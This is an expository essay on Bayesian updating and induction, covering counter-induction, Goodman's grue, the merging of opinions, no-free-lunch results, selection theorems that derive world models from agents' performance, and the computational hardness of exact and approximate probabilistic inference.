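Dominiak and colleagues show that Bayes' rule can be made to fit too many ways of updating if we defend it by treating the report itself as the evidence and assuming that the agent has some opinion about when people make such reports. A way of updating is minimally responsive if, on being told that the truth lies in some set of possibilities, the agent never lowers its credence in any possibility inside the set and always lowers its credence in those outside. They prove that any minimally responsive way of updating fits Bayes' rule for some assignment of probabilities to the reports.

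Someone might assign rain a probability of 0.5, then move to 0.6 if the radio forecast is "rain" and 0.3 if it is "dry". To describe her as a Bayesian, we need a probability of a "rain" forecast that makes her two possible posteriors average out to her prior. That probability is 2/3, since 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.5. She is therefore updating as if the forecast were "rain" before 80% of wet days and about 53% of dry ones. If she had moved to 0.99 and 0.49 instead, we could still have described her as a Bayesian by attributing different opinions about the radio to her.

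The description does exclude some agents. If she moved to 0.6 on hearing "rain" and to 0.7 on hearing "dry", no weighted average of the two could equal her prior of 0.5, and no opinion about the radio would make her a Bayesian. The same is true of people who grow more confident of a theory whatever happens. But requiring an agent's possible posteriors to average out to its prior is much weaker than Bayes' rule as usually understood. An agent could meet this requirement while reacting wildly to some evidence and hardly at all to the rest.

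The claim that capable minds update by Bayes' rule is worth testing only where we can find out how likely they think their evidence is without inferring it from how their credences change. Suppose a doctor hears the figures for the screening programme, including a false alarm rate of 9%, and then tells a patient with a positive result that she has a 90% chance of cancer. From that answer alone, we could describe the doctor as a Bayesian who thinks the false alarm rate is about 0.1%. We can reject that description because she has just been told the rate is 9% and will say so if we ask her.

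## Why agents who update alike can still disagree

An urn contains ten balls, each red or white, and three agents watch as balls are drawn one at a time without replacement. The first three are red. Each agent updates correctly by Bayes' rule, yet their credences that the next ball is red are now 4/5, 1/4 and 2/7. They disagree because they began with different beliefs about how the urn was filled. *Inductive Bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes almost the same three cases.

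| Belief about the urn | First ball red | First three red | First four red | Fourth red, given three reds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every number of red balls from 0 to 10 is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| A monkey chose each ball separately, with a 1/4 chance of red | 1/4 | 1/64 | 1/256 | 1/4 |
| There are five red balls and five white | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/42 | 2/7 |

The last column is the credence in four reds divided by the credence in three. The 4/5 is an instance of Laplace's rule of succession, which gives red a chance of (r + 1)/(m + 2) after r reds in m draws. Laplace in effect assumed an endless supply of balls. Zabell (1989) credits the philosopher C. D. Broad with repeating the analysis in 1918 for a finite urn like this one.

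The agent who accepts the monkey hypothesis learns nothing about the remaining balls from those already drawn, and would still give the next ball a 1/4 chance of being red after nine reds in a row. The agent who believes there were five balls of each color becomes less confident that the next ball will be red with each red ball drawn, because fewer red balls are left.

Two of these agents start with the same credence of 1/2 in red and then move in opposite directions, so a prior must include more than that number. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible sequence of balls. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, finds something "a bit alien" in this, since a Bayesian's response to any evidence she might receive is fixed before she has seen any. Bayes' rule requires her to stick to the responses her prior fixes, but it doesn't determine which prior she starts with.

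An agent could instead divide its credence equally among the three stories about the urn. After three reds, it would give about 72% to the story in which every number of reds is equally likely, 24% to the five of each and 4% to the monkey, and it would give a fourth red about 65%. This agent can learn which story is right, but its equal division is also a prior, and another agent could start with a different one.

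### Reasoning against induction

Induction is inference from what one has observed to what one has not. Yudkowsky imagines minds that do this in reverse, expecting an event less the more often it has happened. For the urn, they use Laplace's rule with the colours swapped, so after r red balls and w white ones they give red a chance of (w + 1)/(r + w + 2). After three reds and no whites, that chance is 1/5. They keep using this method even though it always fails, because they take its past failures as evidence that it will work next time.

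Our own defence of induction has the same form as that reply. In *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson gives the example of bread, which people expect to nourish them tomorrow because it has nourished them so far. If someone asks why the past should be a guide to the future, answering that it always has been is itself an inductive argument, so it will convince only people who already reason inductively. David Hume raised this difficulty in the eighteenth century.

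Nothing in the laws of probability excludes these minds. Any rule that gives the next ball a probability after every possible history also gives a probability to every sequence, by multiplication, so it amounts to a coherent prior. But the prior performs very differently in different worlds. Here are the probabilities that the two rules give to two sequences of ten balls, drawn this time from an endless supply:

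| Sequence | Laplace's rule | The reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reds | 1/11 | 1/39,916,800 |
| Red and white alternating | 1/2,772 | 1/462 |

The reversed rule does six times better if the colours alternate, and millions of times worse if they are all the same. A mind that uses it is in effect betting that outcomes will even out, like a gambler who thinks red is due at roulette.

Unlike induction, counter-induction still undermines its own successes. Suppose the balls do alternate and the reversed rule begins to succeed. A mind that reasoned counter-inductively about its methods, as well as about balls, would then expect the rule to stop working and would drop it. It would also have to distrust every other skill, such as walking, as soon as it acquired it. This suggests that a mind could be counter-inductive about roulette wheels far more easily than about everything, though it doesn't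 answer Hume.

### Grue

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that "expect the future to be like the past" can lead to conflicting predictions. An emerald is "grue" if it is examined before midnight tonight and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. If people have examined 99 emeralds so far and all were green, then all 99 were also grue. Someone who applies Laplace's rule to "green" gives the next emerald a 100/101 chance of being green. Someone who applies the same rule to "grue" gives it a 100/101 chance of being blue if nobody examines it until tomorrow. Both expect the future to be like the past, and they make the same predictions about any emerald examined before midnight.

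Neth reduces the puzzle to two emeralds, where "grue" means green if examined first and blue if examined second. An agent that thinks zero, one and two green emeralds are equally likely will raise its credence that the second is green from 1/2 to 2/3 after seeing that the first is green. An agent that thinks the same about the number of grue emeralds will lower that credence to 1/3. So an agent that seems to reason against induction about one property may be using ordinary induction about another.

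People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before midnight, otherwise green) would have to mention a time to define "green", just as English speakers have to mention one to define "grue". So the mention of a time doesn't by itself show that "grue" is the more artificial word.

Neth considers a better objection, which does not depend on vocabulary. If we pick emeralds at random, and their colours do not depend on when we look at them, then every sequence with the same number of green emeralds should be equally probable, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. With three or more emeralds, the prior that treats all numbers of grue emeralds as equally likely violates this condition.

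This is a good reason for us to ignore "grue", but it rests on our belief that the colours of emeralds do not depend on when we look, which a grue-minded agent does not share. Nor could a capable mind assume that order never matters, because it could not then learn that day follows night. Neth points out that an agent with an exchangeable prior, which ignores order, will never come to expect green and blue to keep alternating, however long it watches them do so. If it starts by treating every number of green emeralds as equally likely, its credence that the next one is green will hover around 1/2.

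### When shared evidence produces agreement

Disagreements about priors often matter less as evidence accumulates. Suppose two agents watch balls being drawn from an endless urn in which half the balls are red. One agent uses Laplace's rule, and the other reasons as if it had already seen ten more red balls.

| Balls drawn, half of them red | Laplace's rule | As if ten extra reds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
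| 10 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.505 |

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result about two agents who have different priors and watch the same endless stream of data. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, if the agents give zero probability to exactly the same events, each should be certain that their credences about the whole future of the stream will become arbitrarily close to each other. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, state the condition more simply as a requirement that the agents agree on what is possible.

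That is a stronger condition than it sounds, because the events include facts about the long run. If the supply of balls is endless, the agent who believes in the monkey is certain that a quarter of them will be red in the long run and rules out every other proportion, while an agent who uses Laplace's rule leaves them all open. If half of the balls turn out to be red, the believer in the monkey will still put the chance of red at 1/4 after a billion draws, and the two agents will never agree.

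Even when the condition holds, the theorem sets no limit on how long agreement takes. If the second agent in the table had reasoned as if it had already seen a million reds, then after 1,000 real draws, half of them red, it would still give the next ball a 99.95% chance of being red. The theorem also covers only beliefs about what will appear in the stream, so the agents could watch balls forever and still disagree about whether the person who filled the urn was left-handed.

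In the short run, shared evidence can push people further apart. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, imagine two polling experts and an election with four candidates, two from each party. One expert gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning and the other gives it 7/12. They then learn who won each party's primary. One expert considers the first party's nominee its weaker candidate, and the other considers the same person its stronger. Their credences that the first party will win move to 1/3 and 2/3, though neither has made a mistake. Such divergence happens whenever the person more confident of a claim thinks the evidence more likely if the claim is true, and the less confident person thinks it more likely if the claim is false.

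The experts may agree again after the election, because the result will show who was right. But Nielsen and Stewart also prove that under a slightly weaker version of Blackwell and Dubins's condition, an agent need only be certain that it and the other agent will eventually either agree or polarise, not that they will agree.

### Whether success picks out a prior

A simple count suggests that performance cannot settle which prior a capable mind must have. Three balls, each red or white, can appear in eight possible sequences. Whatever the first two colours are, one sequence continues them with red and another with white, so any rule for guessing the third ball from the first two is right in exactly four of the eight. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, generalises this count. When all possible worlds are given equal weight, no learner is more accurate on average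 than any other, even one that reasons against induction.

The usual reply is that the actual world is not a uniform draw from the possible ones. Giving equal weight to every sequence is itself a prior, and an odd one, because it treats each ball as the toss of a fair coin. As Neth notes, George Boole saw in the nineteenth century that nobody who starts from this prior can learn anything. After 99 green emeralds, the chance that the hundredth is green would still be 1/2. The theorem therefore assumes that the past is no guide to the future, which is why no method of learning helps. The reply seems right to me about what we should expect, but it wouldn't persuade someone who really held the uniform prior, because they would regard the order of the world so far as a coincidence.

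The uniform prior is also easy to improve on. Suppose an agent puts one millionth of its credence on the hypothesis that all emeralds are the same colour and spreads the rest uniformly over the sequences. After 21 green emeralds in a row, it considers the hypothesis more likely than not, and after 41 the odds in favour are about a million to one. If the colours are instead like coin tosses, the reasoning behind the ln N bound shows that the agent's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of the uniform prior by at most about 0.000001. An agent can therefore be open to learning a pattern with very little added loss. But it has only one unit of credence to divide among infinitely many patterns, including grue-like ones, so it has to favour some over others.

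Several philosophers have looked for a defence of induction that assumes nothing about which world we are in. In the 1930s and 1940s, Hans Reichenbach considered someone who wants to know the long-run proportion of red balls and always estimates that it equals the proportion so far. If there is a long-run proportion, her estimates must eventually get as close to it as she likes, because that is what it means for the proportion to have a limit. If there isn't one, no method will find it. She therefore has nothing to lose by using induction. Reichenbach compared her to a blind man lost in the mountains who feels his way along a path with a stick because he has no other way to reach safety, though he doesn't know that the path leads there.

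The main problem, according to *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, is that Reichenbach's method is only guaranteed to reach the true proportion eventually, which may be far too late. Other methods have the same guarantee. Someone who guessed at random for the first billion balls and only then began to use the observed proportion would also reach it eventually. Salmon, in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, acknowledges that Reichenbach's argument has not persuaded most other philosophers.

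In *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, Enoch and Schechter extend Reichenbach's idea from induction to modus ponens, perception, memory and inference to the best explanation. Like Schechter's later treatment of the aliens, their account relies on projects that reason requires us to pursue, such as explaining the world. We are justified in using a method as basic if we could succeed in such a project by using it, and could not succeed if the method were ineffective. Affirming the consequent fails this test because we can explain the world even though that rule is ineffective.

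One objection is that needing a method is not evidence that it leads to the truth. Enoch and Schechter say that a bribe to believe something would give you a practical reason to believe it, but would not justify the belief in the sense they care about. A critic can say the same about the importance of a project. They answer that their question is whether a thinker is being responsible, and that relying on a method without evidence can be responsible when the project cannot succeed if the method fails. Even if they are right, their argument allows for different methods. It concerns what beings with our constitution need, and they accept that a close relative of inference to the best explanation might do equally well. Schechter later wrote that he was much more confident of the view's general shape than of its details.

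Gerhard Schurz defends induction by applying it to methods of prediction instead of to balls or emeralds. His meta-inductivist treats the available methods much as the Bayesian mixture treated its weather forecasters, relying more on those that have done well. If a clairvoyant's predictions keep coming true, the meta-inductivist will soon copy the clairvoyant. The meta-inductivist therefore has a similar guarantee of low regret, whatever the world is like, provided that the methods are finite in number and suitably scored. Unlike Reichenbach's argument, this guarantee limits how far the meta-inductivist can fall behind the best method at any stage. Schurz then argues that we should rely on ordinary induction for now because it has the best record so far.

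This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because many small shortfalls in disorderly worlds can balance large gains in orderly ones. It is the strongest of the three defences, but the meta-inductivist can do only as well as the available methods. Past success also cannot decide between methods with the same record. At midnight, the method that projects "green" and the method that projects "grue" have both been right about all 99 emeralds, so the meta-inductivist gives them equal weight and cannot predict the colour of the next one. A few more emeralds will settle this case, but they cannot rule out versions of "grue" that change over next week or next century.

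### What a capable mind in our world would need

A mind that does well at many tasks in our world has to let some observations change its expectations about others, which rules out the uniform prior. It also has to give weight, from early on, to the kinds of pattern the world contains, including stable proportions (such as the share of patients who recover), cycles, trends and causes. An exchangeable prior cannot pick up the last three. A mind that reasoned against induction about food, fire and falling would not survive long enough to become capable.

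How closely a capable mind's starting credences must match ours depends on how much evidence it gets and how much harm its mistakes do. Suppose one mind's starting odds on the correct pattern are a thousand times lower than another's. If each observation doubles the odds, ten more observations make up the difference. If each is as strong as a positive result in the cancer screening example, three are enough. Minds with very different priors can therefore become equally capable where observations are plentiful and errors do little harm. But a mind that needs ten extra meals to learn which mushrooms are poisonous may not survive them, and in such cases evolution or an engineer has to supply roughly the right expectations in advance.

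A mind's past success hardly constrains what it expects on questions where no evidence has arrived yet. Two minds could have predicted the colour of every emerald correctly up to midnight and still expect different colours in the morning. If we think a successful mind is far more likely to expect green, because simple and familiar patterns have served us well, we are relying on our own prior.

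## What good performance requires inside an agent

The mixture of weather forecasters predicts well by updating, but that does not show that every good predictor must update. A proof that good performance requires a certain internal structure must assume only that an agent performs well, and derive the structure from that. Researchers call such a proof a selection theorem. The arguments from sure loss and accuracy are not selection theorems, because they start with an agent that already has credences.

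### The good regulator theorem

An early attempt to say what good performance requires came from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered regulators such as an airport control tower, whose actions combine with the state of some system to produce an outcome. They defined a good regulator as one that keeps the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how much the outcomes vary, and is zero if the outcome is always the same and highest if all possible outcomes are equally common. They proved that in the simplest of the best regulators, the state of the system determines the action. They called such a regulator a model of the system, and concluded that a brain must form models of its environment to keep its owner alive efficiently.

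To prove this, suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes produces outcome 1 and sometimes outcome 2. If it always produced whichever was more common overall, the outcomes would be less evenly spread and the entropy would fall. So a regulator that varies the outcome within a state is not among the best. If several actions lead to the same outcome, the regulator can always use the same one without doing worse. Conant and Ashby conceded that switching between them can be just as successful, but they considered it unnecessarily complex.

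But the action can depend on the state in a trivial way. In a deep wine cellar that stays at 12 degrees whatever the weather, the best temperature controller always does nothing. Doing nothing is a constant function of the weather, so by Conant and Ashby's definition the controller is a model of the weather. Their measure of success is also odd, because it is based only on how low the entropy of the outcome is. If a heating system kept a house at exactly 5 degrees all winter, the temperature would have zero entropy and the system would count as perfectly successful, even though the house would be too cold.

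*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth 2021) adds that the proof gives the regulator the system's state directly, so the regulator doesn't have to work it out. The theorem can be repaired, but the repaired version shows only that the best regulators behave as if they first worked out the state and then acted on it. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani 2024) argues that a real internal model must make predictions that represent features of the system, in a form the agent can use to guide its actions. By that standard the cellar controller has no internal model, because it makes no predictions.

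Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that whenever an agent can keep things within acceptable limits, an observer can describe it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them on what it senses. A thermostat that holds a room between 19 and 25 degrees is one such agent. These beliefs are only sets of possibilities, without probabilities, and they belong to the observer's description as much as to the agent. Virgo and colleagues accept that some models are trivial, and for the cellar controller, one belief that never changes would be enough.

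Wentworth's own theorem has a stronger conclusion because it requires more of the agent. The agent receives information in two stages. After the first, it stores as little as possible while keeping what it may need later. The second stage determines which decision the agent faces, and the agent must then choose as well as possible given all the information it has received. The possible decisions must also be varied enough that whenever two first-stage findings would give a Bayesian different posteriors, at least one decision calls for different choices. Wentworth proves that under these conditions, what the agent stores must correspond one to one with the Bayesian posterior.

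Suppose the cancer screening clinic puts a coloured sticker on each woman's file before the doctor knows which treatments are available. The chance of cancer is about 9% after one positive result and about 50% after two. If a treatment might turn up that is worth giving only above 30%, women with one positive result need a different colour from women with two. A woman with a positive result and then a negative one has the same chance of cancer, about 1.1%, as a woman with those results in the opposite order, so the clinic gives them the same colour to use fewer colours. The stickers therefore carry the information in the posterior, but nobody has to write a number on them, and the clinic might have arrived at its system by trial and error.

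### Reading a model from an agent's decisions

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent would make nearly the best decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, one can use those decisions to reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment. In one of their examples of such a change, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment. She knows about the treatment but must judge which patients are at high risk before she has any chance to experiment.

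In a simplified case, suppose the doctor puts a patient on the high-risk list whenever the chance of an infection is above 20%. We tell her that some fraction of the patients, chosen at random, have already been cured, and we raise that fraction until she stops listing anyone. If she stops at 60%, then 40% of the original infection rate is 20%, so she was treating the original rate as 50%. We can also test which way she thinks causation runs. If we tell her that a drug has brought down every patient's fever, a good doctor keeps infected patients on the list, because lowering a fever does not cure an infection.

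The theorem requires the agent to handle changes to every relevant feature of the environment, and at least some of those changes must alter the best decision. Weak causal links may be impossible to recover if the agent's decisions are not optimal. The decision also must not affect the thing it is about, so the theorem covers diagnosing patients but not treating them. Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended.

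*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions change their environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

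Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy, meaning what it would do for every goal after every history, determines an approximate world model. This model is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Suppose a robot faces a door that opens on 70% of pushes. We give the robot a goal with two branches: push ten times and have the door open at most r times, or push ten times and have it open more than r times. The robot's first move commits it to one branch. The door opens at most six times with probability 0.35, and at most seven times with probability 0.62, so the robot does best to choose "more than r" when r is 6 or less, and "at most r" when r is 7 or more. By varying r and finding where the robot switches, we can infer that the door opens on roughly 70% of pushes, without watching the door. With a thousand pushes instead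 of ten, we could estimate the probability to within about 0.001.

For an agent that makes mistakes, the estimate of a transition probability P satisfies

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5, goals have up to 101 steps and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best success rate, the probability it encodes is off by at most 0.075. If the agent achieves only a tenth of the best success rate, but on goals of 10,001 steps, the error is at most about 0.022. An agent that usually fails must therefore still encode the probability accurately if its goals are long enough. For rare events, however, the allowed error can exceed the probability itself. Under the conditions of the first example, the bound for an event with probability 0.001 is 0.0047, nearly five times that probability, so the agent could ignore the event altogether.

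An agent needs to know very little to do well at goals that look only one step ahead. For example, an agent that wants to get outside in one move only has to choose whichever of two doors is more likely to open. Its choice shows which door that is but not how likely either is to open, since both could be almost certain to open or almost certain to stick. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can put any useful bound on these probabilities by studying an agent that is optimal only at such goals.

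They also tested their method on agents that didn't meet its assumptions. They trained the agents on records of random behaviour in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. So the method may need only good average performance from an agent, at least in a small world.

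### Prediction as a choice between two bets

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a result for average performance, and also allows agents to act partly at random. The central idea is to turn each prediction into a choice between two bets, exactly one of which will win. Call the better side's chance of winning 0.5 + m, so that the worse side's is 0.5 − m. If the agent chooses the worse side with probability w, its chance of winning is

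(1 − w)(0.5 + m) + w(0.5 − m) = 0.5 + m − 2mw

Nayebi defines regret as the fraction of the best possible chance of winning that the agent gives up. That is 2mw divided by 0.5 + m, or

regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

Suppose the better side wins 75% of the time, so m = 0.25. The fraction 4m/(1 + 2m) is then 2/3, and an agent with a regret of 0.05 must be choosing the worse side with probability 0.05 ÷ (2/3) = 0.075. It wins 71.25% of the time, which is 95% of 75%. But if the better side wins only 51% of the time, always choosing the worse side produces a regret of 0.039. We can therefore infer from low regret which side an agent favours only when the sides are clearly unequal.

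Nayebi gets a world model out of these bets by using goals like the one about the sticky door. To estimate how often the door opens, we add up the probabilities that the agent chooses "more than r" for each threshold r from 0 to n, subtract a half and divide by n. Suppose n is 10 and the door opens 70% of the time. The best agent would choose "more than r" for the seven thresholds from 0 to 6, which gives an estimate of (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. An agent that wavers near the switch, choosing "more than 6" with probability 0.8 and "more than 7" with probability 0.3, gives 0.66. Wavering has little effect on the estimate because it happens mostly where the two sides of the bet are nearly even.

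The average error over all transitions is at most about

t/√n + (average regret)/c

where c is the value of 4m/(1 + 2m) at a margin that we choose to count as clear, and t is a constant that grows with that margin. For a margin of 0.25, c is 2/3 and t is about 1.73. With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 0.01, the average error is therefore at most about 0.03. With a single attempt the bound is useless, which agrees with what Richens and colleagues found about short-sighted goals.

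### Why memory must keep some histories apart

An agent often cannot see the facts that matter. Two patients may look equally healthy today, although one got a rash after taking penicillin last year. In such cases, Nayebi asks the agent to bet on whether some event will follow a given series of actions, such as a rash after a dose of penicillin.

Suppose the chance of a rash is 75% for the first patient and 25% for the second, and nothing in the doctor's memory distinguishes them. She must bet on a rash with the same probability for both. If she always bets on a rash, her regret is zero for the first patient and 2/3 for the second. If she never does, these values are swapped. Her average regret across the two patients is 1/3 however often she bets on a rash. If pairs like this make up 30% of her cases, her overall regret is at least 0.1. So a doctor with lower regret must remember something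 that distinguishes the two patients. Nayebi proves the same for any agent and any histories that look alike at present but for which opposite bets are better by a clear margin.

An agent can store two histories as the same memory state, even if they predict different futures, when they call for the same bets. An agent that gives rain a 60% chance and one that gives it 90% will both bet on rain at even odds. Nayebi shows that in some environments no number of even-odds bets could distinguish such agents. To measure a credence, we have to offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then vary that chance. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05 if the agent has no regret and at most 0.15 if its average regret is 0.01. So good performance requires an agent to represent the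 size of a posterior probability only if its tasks depend on that size. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the world-model result to partially observed environments.

If some of the doctor's tasks concern rashes and others concern X-rays, she cannot keep her overall regret low without remembering the distinctions that each group requires, unless that group is a tiny share of the whole. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, though a single undivided memory could satisfy it. If a famine reverses the right bet about finding food, and the agent cannot tell from what it currently sees whether there is one, it must keep track of whether a famine is under way. Nayebi compares the function of such lasting, widely used variables to that of emotions, without claiming that the agent feels anything.

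Agents that do well at the same tasks must therefore share some distinctions. Nayebi proves that two agents' memories draw exactly the same distinctions under these conditions:

- Both agents' regret approaches zero on the same tasks.
- Neither memory separates histories that call for the same clear bets.
- Whenever two histories differ in the clear bets they call for, the tasks include one on which the right bets are opposite, both by a clear margin.

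The states of the two memories then match one to one, at least for histories that the tasks cover. For instance, one doctor may write "allergic" where another writes "code 7". But if the second doctor also records eye colour, her notes can still be translated into his, while his lack the information needed to recover hers. Most real memories contain many details that never affect a decision, so the condition that rules out such extras is hard to meet.

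Nayebi connects this result with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that general learning pressures push AI systems towards a shared statistical model of reality. The theorem gives some reason to expect such convergence among systems that face the same tests and store little beyond what those tests require. But it concerns which situations the systems distinguish, and they could encode those distinctions in very different ways. Researchers have to measure how far trained networks do converge.

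### Carrying information without calculating

An agent watching balls come out of an endless urn could keep one count of red balls and another of white, and bet according to Laplace's rule. The two counts contain all the information in a Bayesian posterior about the urn. When a red ball appears, the agent adds one to the red count, without ever multiplying a prior by a likelihood.

Virgo and colleagues make this precise by proposing that an observer may interpret a system as Bayesian if the observer can assign credences to its internal states so that every change of state matches Bayes' rule. The counters meet this condition under at least two priors, since the observer could also interpret them as belonging to an agent that reasons as if it had already seen ten more red balls. Only the agent's bets show which prior to attribute to it. So an agent can move between its states exactly as Bayes'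 rule requires without calculating by the rule or containing a statement of its prior. Someone willing to call the counts credences can say that the agent has the habit of updating.

The theorems also do not show that a capable agent must represent anything with the word "if". After testing the robot, an observer can write down "if the robot pushes the door, it opens with probability 0.7" and reason from that sentence. The robot itself may have only connections from its situation and goals to its actions, much like the wired program that reports when the library closes. Richens and colleagues state that they have shown that a model exists in the policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. This is a weak sense of having a model, but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also uses it, noting that even an action policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model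 of the world.

Some conditionals make no difference to performance. Nayebi's example amounts to a lamp that comes on half the time, whether or not you press a button. In one version of the machine, a hidden coin toss decides each time whether the lamp comes on. In another, pressing the button reverses the result of the toss. Suppose you don't press the button and the lamp comes on. If you had pressed it, the lamp would still have come on in the first machine but not in the second. An agent could predict and control the lamp as well as anyone without having a view on what would have happened.

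The theorems come closest to requiring modus ponens when an agent has to act on what people tell it. Suppose a reliable keeper tells an agent one of two rules each morning. A lamp then lights up briefly, and later the agent has to choose a side.

| What the keeper says | Lamp | Where the food is |
|---|---|---|
| If the lamp is red, the food is on the left; if green, on the right | Red | Left |
| If the lamp is red, the food is on the left; if green, on the right | Green | Right |
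| If the lamp is red, the food is on the right; if green, on the left | Red | Right |
| If the lamp is red, the food is on the right; if green, on the left | Green | Left |

Until the lamp shows, a successful agent must remember which rule it heard. Afterwards it only has to remember the side, so the smallest sufficient memory is in the same state in the first and last rows. The agent has gone from a conditional and its "if" part to a state it occupies exactly when the food is on the left, which is very like using modus ponens. But four fixed connections would be enough, and an agent built that way would fail if the keeper mentioned a bell instead of a lamp. The tasks would have to include many different conditionals to require more than this. As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw a distinction that its tasks never test.

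### An agent that looks everything up

Good performance, even on a very wide range of tasks, does not determine how an agent works. Richens and colleagues count any assignment of actions to histories and goals as a policy, which includes a giant table listing the best action for every possible history and goal. An agent that does nothing but look up its next action in this table performs perfectly, so their theorem applies to it, and an observer could use the table's entries to work out how often the sticky door opens. The agent also satisfies Nayebi's requirement on memory, because the whole history determines which entry it uses.

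This agent even passes the test that separated the two library programs, handling new conditionals, because its table contains the right responses for histories in which somebody states a conditional for the first time. We can distinguish it from the sentence program only by changing what is inside them. Deleting a conditional from the sentence program changes every answer that depended on it, whereas changing one entry in the table changes one response. The sentence program applies the same built-in step to many conditionals, and no part of the table does this.

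Davidson's interpreter and Dennett's predictor attribute beliefs on the basis of behaviour and surroundings, and the table would give them as much evidence as a person would. Anyone who objects that the agent has no beliefs, and so is not a mind, has to say that having beliefs also depends on how a system works inside. If someone made the table on purpose, they probably had to infer the right actions beforehand, but that doesn't show that the agent using the table infers anything. The same entries would work just as well if they had come about by chance.

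The table's size is a much more serious problem. In a world with 20 states and five actions, like the one Richens and colleagues used in their experiment, there can be up to 2 × 10²¹ different histories after only ten actions. After 50 actions there can be 2 × 10¹⁰¹, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, and the table needs a separate entry for each goal. So no physical agent could handle long and varied tasks with such a table. It would have to reuse the same parts in many situations, which works only if it exploits what those situations have in common. A general step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B" is one way to do this, since the same mechanism handles every conditional the agent hears. But the need for such a mechanism comes from the shortage of space, and the theorems about performance put no limit on space.

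## What limited minds do and the evidence from people

Physical agents have limited time as well as limited space. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Cherniak (1988) calculated how long it would take to use a truth table to check whether a person's beliefs are consistent. The table has a line for every combination of true and false, so n independent propositions need 2ⁿ lines. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks one line in the time light takes to cross a proton. If it had started at the big bang, which he put at 20 billion years ago, it would have checked fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ lines by now. It would not have finished the table for 138 propositions, which has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ lines. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more propositions, whereas Cherniak roughly estimated that an adult's general knowledge contains 100,000 entries.

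Truth tables are slow, and some programs can quickly settle far larger consistency problems when the problems have a helpful structure. But no known method is fast in every case. As Cherniak points out, Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence and every set of premises in the ordinary logic of "all" and "some", whether the sentence follows from the premises. So an agent that always knew what followed from its beliefs would be doing something that no computer could do, even with unlimited time.

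### The cost of exact updating

Bayes' rule is easy to apply to one disease and one test. But 30 yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in more than a billion ways, and a full prior needs a probability for each. A Bayesian network needs far fewer numbers because it records only how each fact depends directly on a few others, such as how a cough depends on flu and smoking. If no fact depends directly on more than three others, 240 numbers are enough. Working out a posterior from those numbers can still take an extremely long time.

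In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A problem is in the class NP if we can check a proposed solution quickly, as we can with a completed sudoku. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give us a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that this is still a conjecture.

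Updating is hard because a network can contain a consistency problem. Suppose we want to know whether any combination of true and false for 20 propositions satisfies a complicated formula. If a fair coin decides each proposition, the probability that the formula is true is the number of combinations that satisfy it, divided by 2²⁰. Anyone who could calculate that probability exactly would know whether any combination satisfies the formula.

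Approximating a posterior probability is also NP-hard, as Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993. According to the textbook section *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, this is true even if the estimate only has to be within 0.5 of the right answer.

The reason is that evidence can magnify tiny probabilities. Suppose a lamp lights in just two cases: an extra coin lands heads and the formula is true, or the extra coin lands tails and 30 further coins all land heads. If the lamp is lit and no combination satisfies the formula, the probability that the extra coin landed heads is 0. If at least one combination satisfies it, the odds on heads are at least 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻³⁰, or 1,024 to 1, so the probability is above 0.999. We could therefore use even a very rough estimate of this probability to work out whether the formula can be satisfied.

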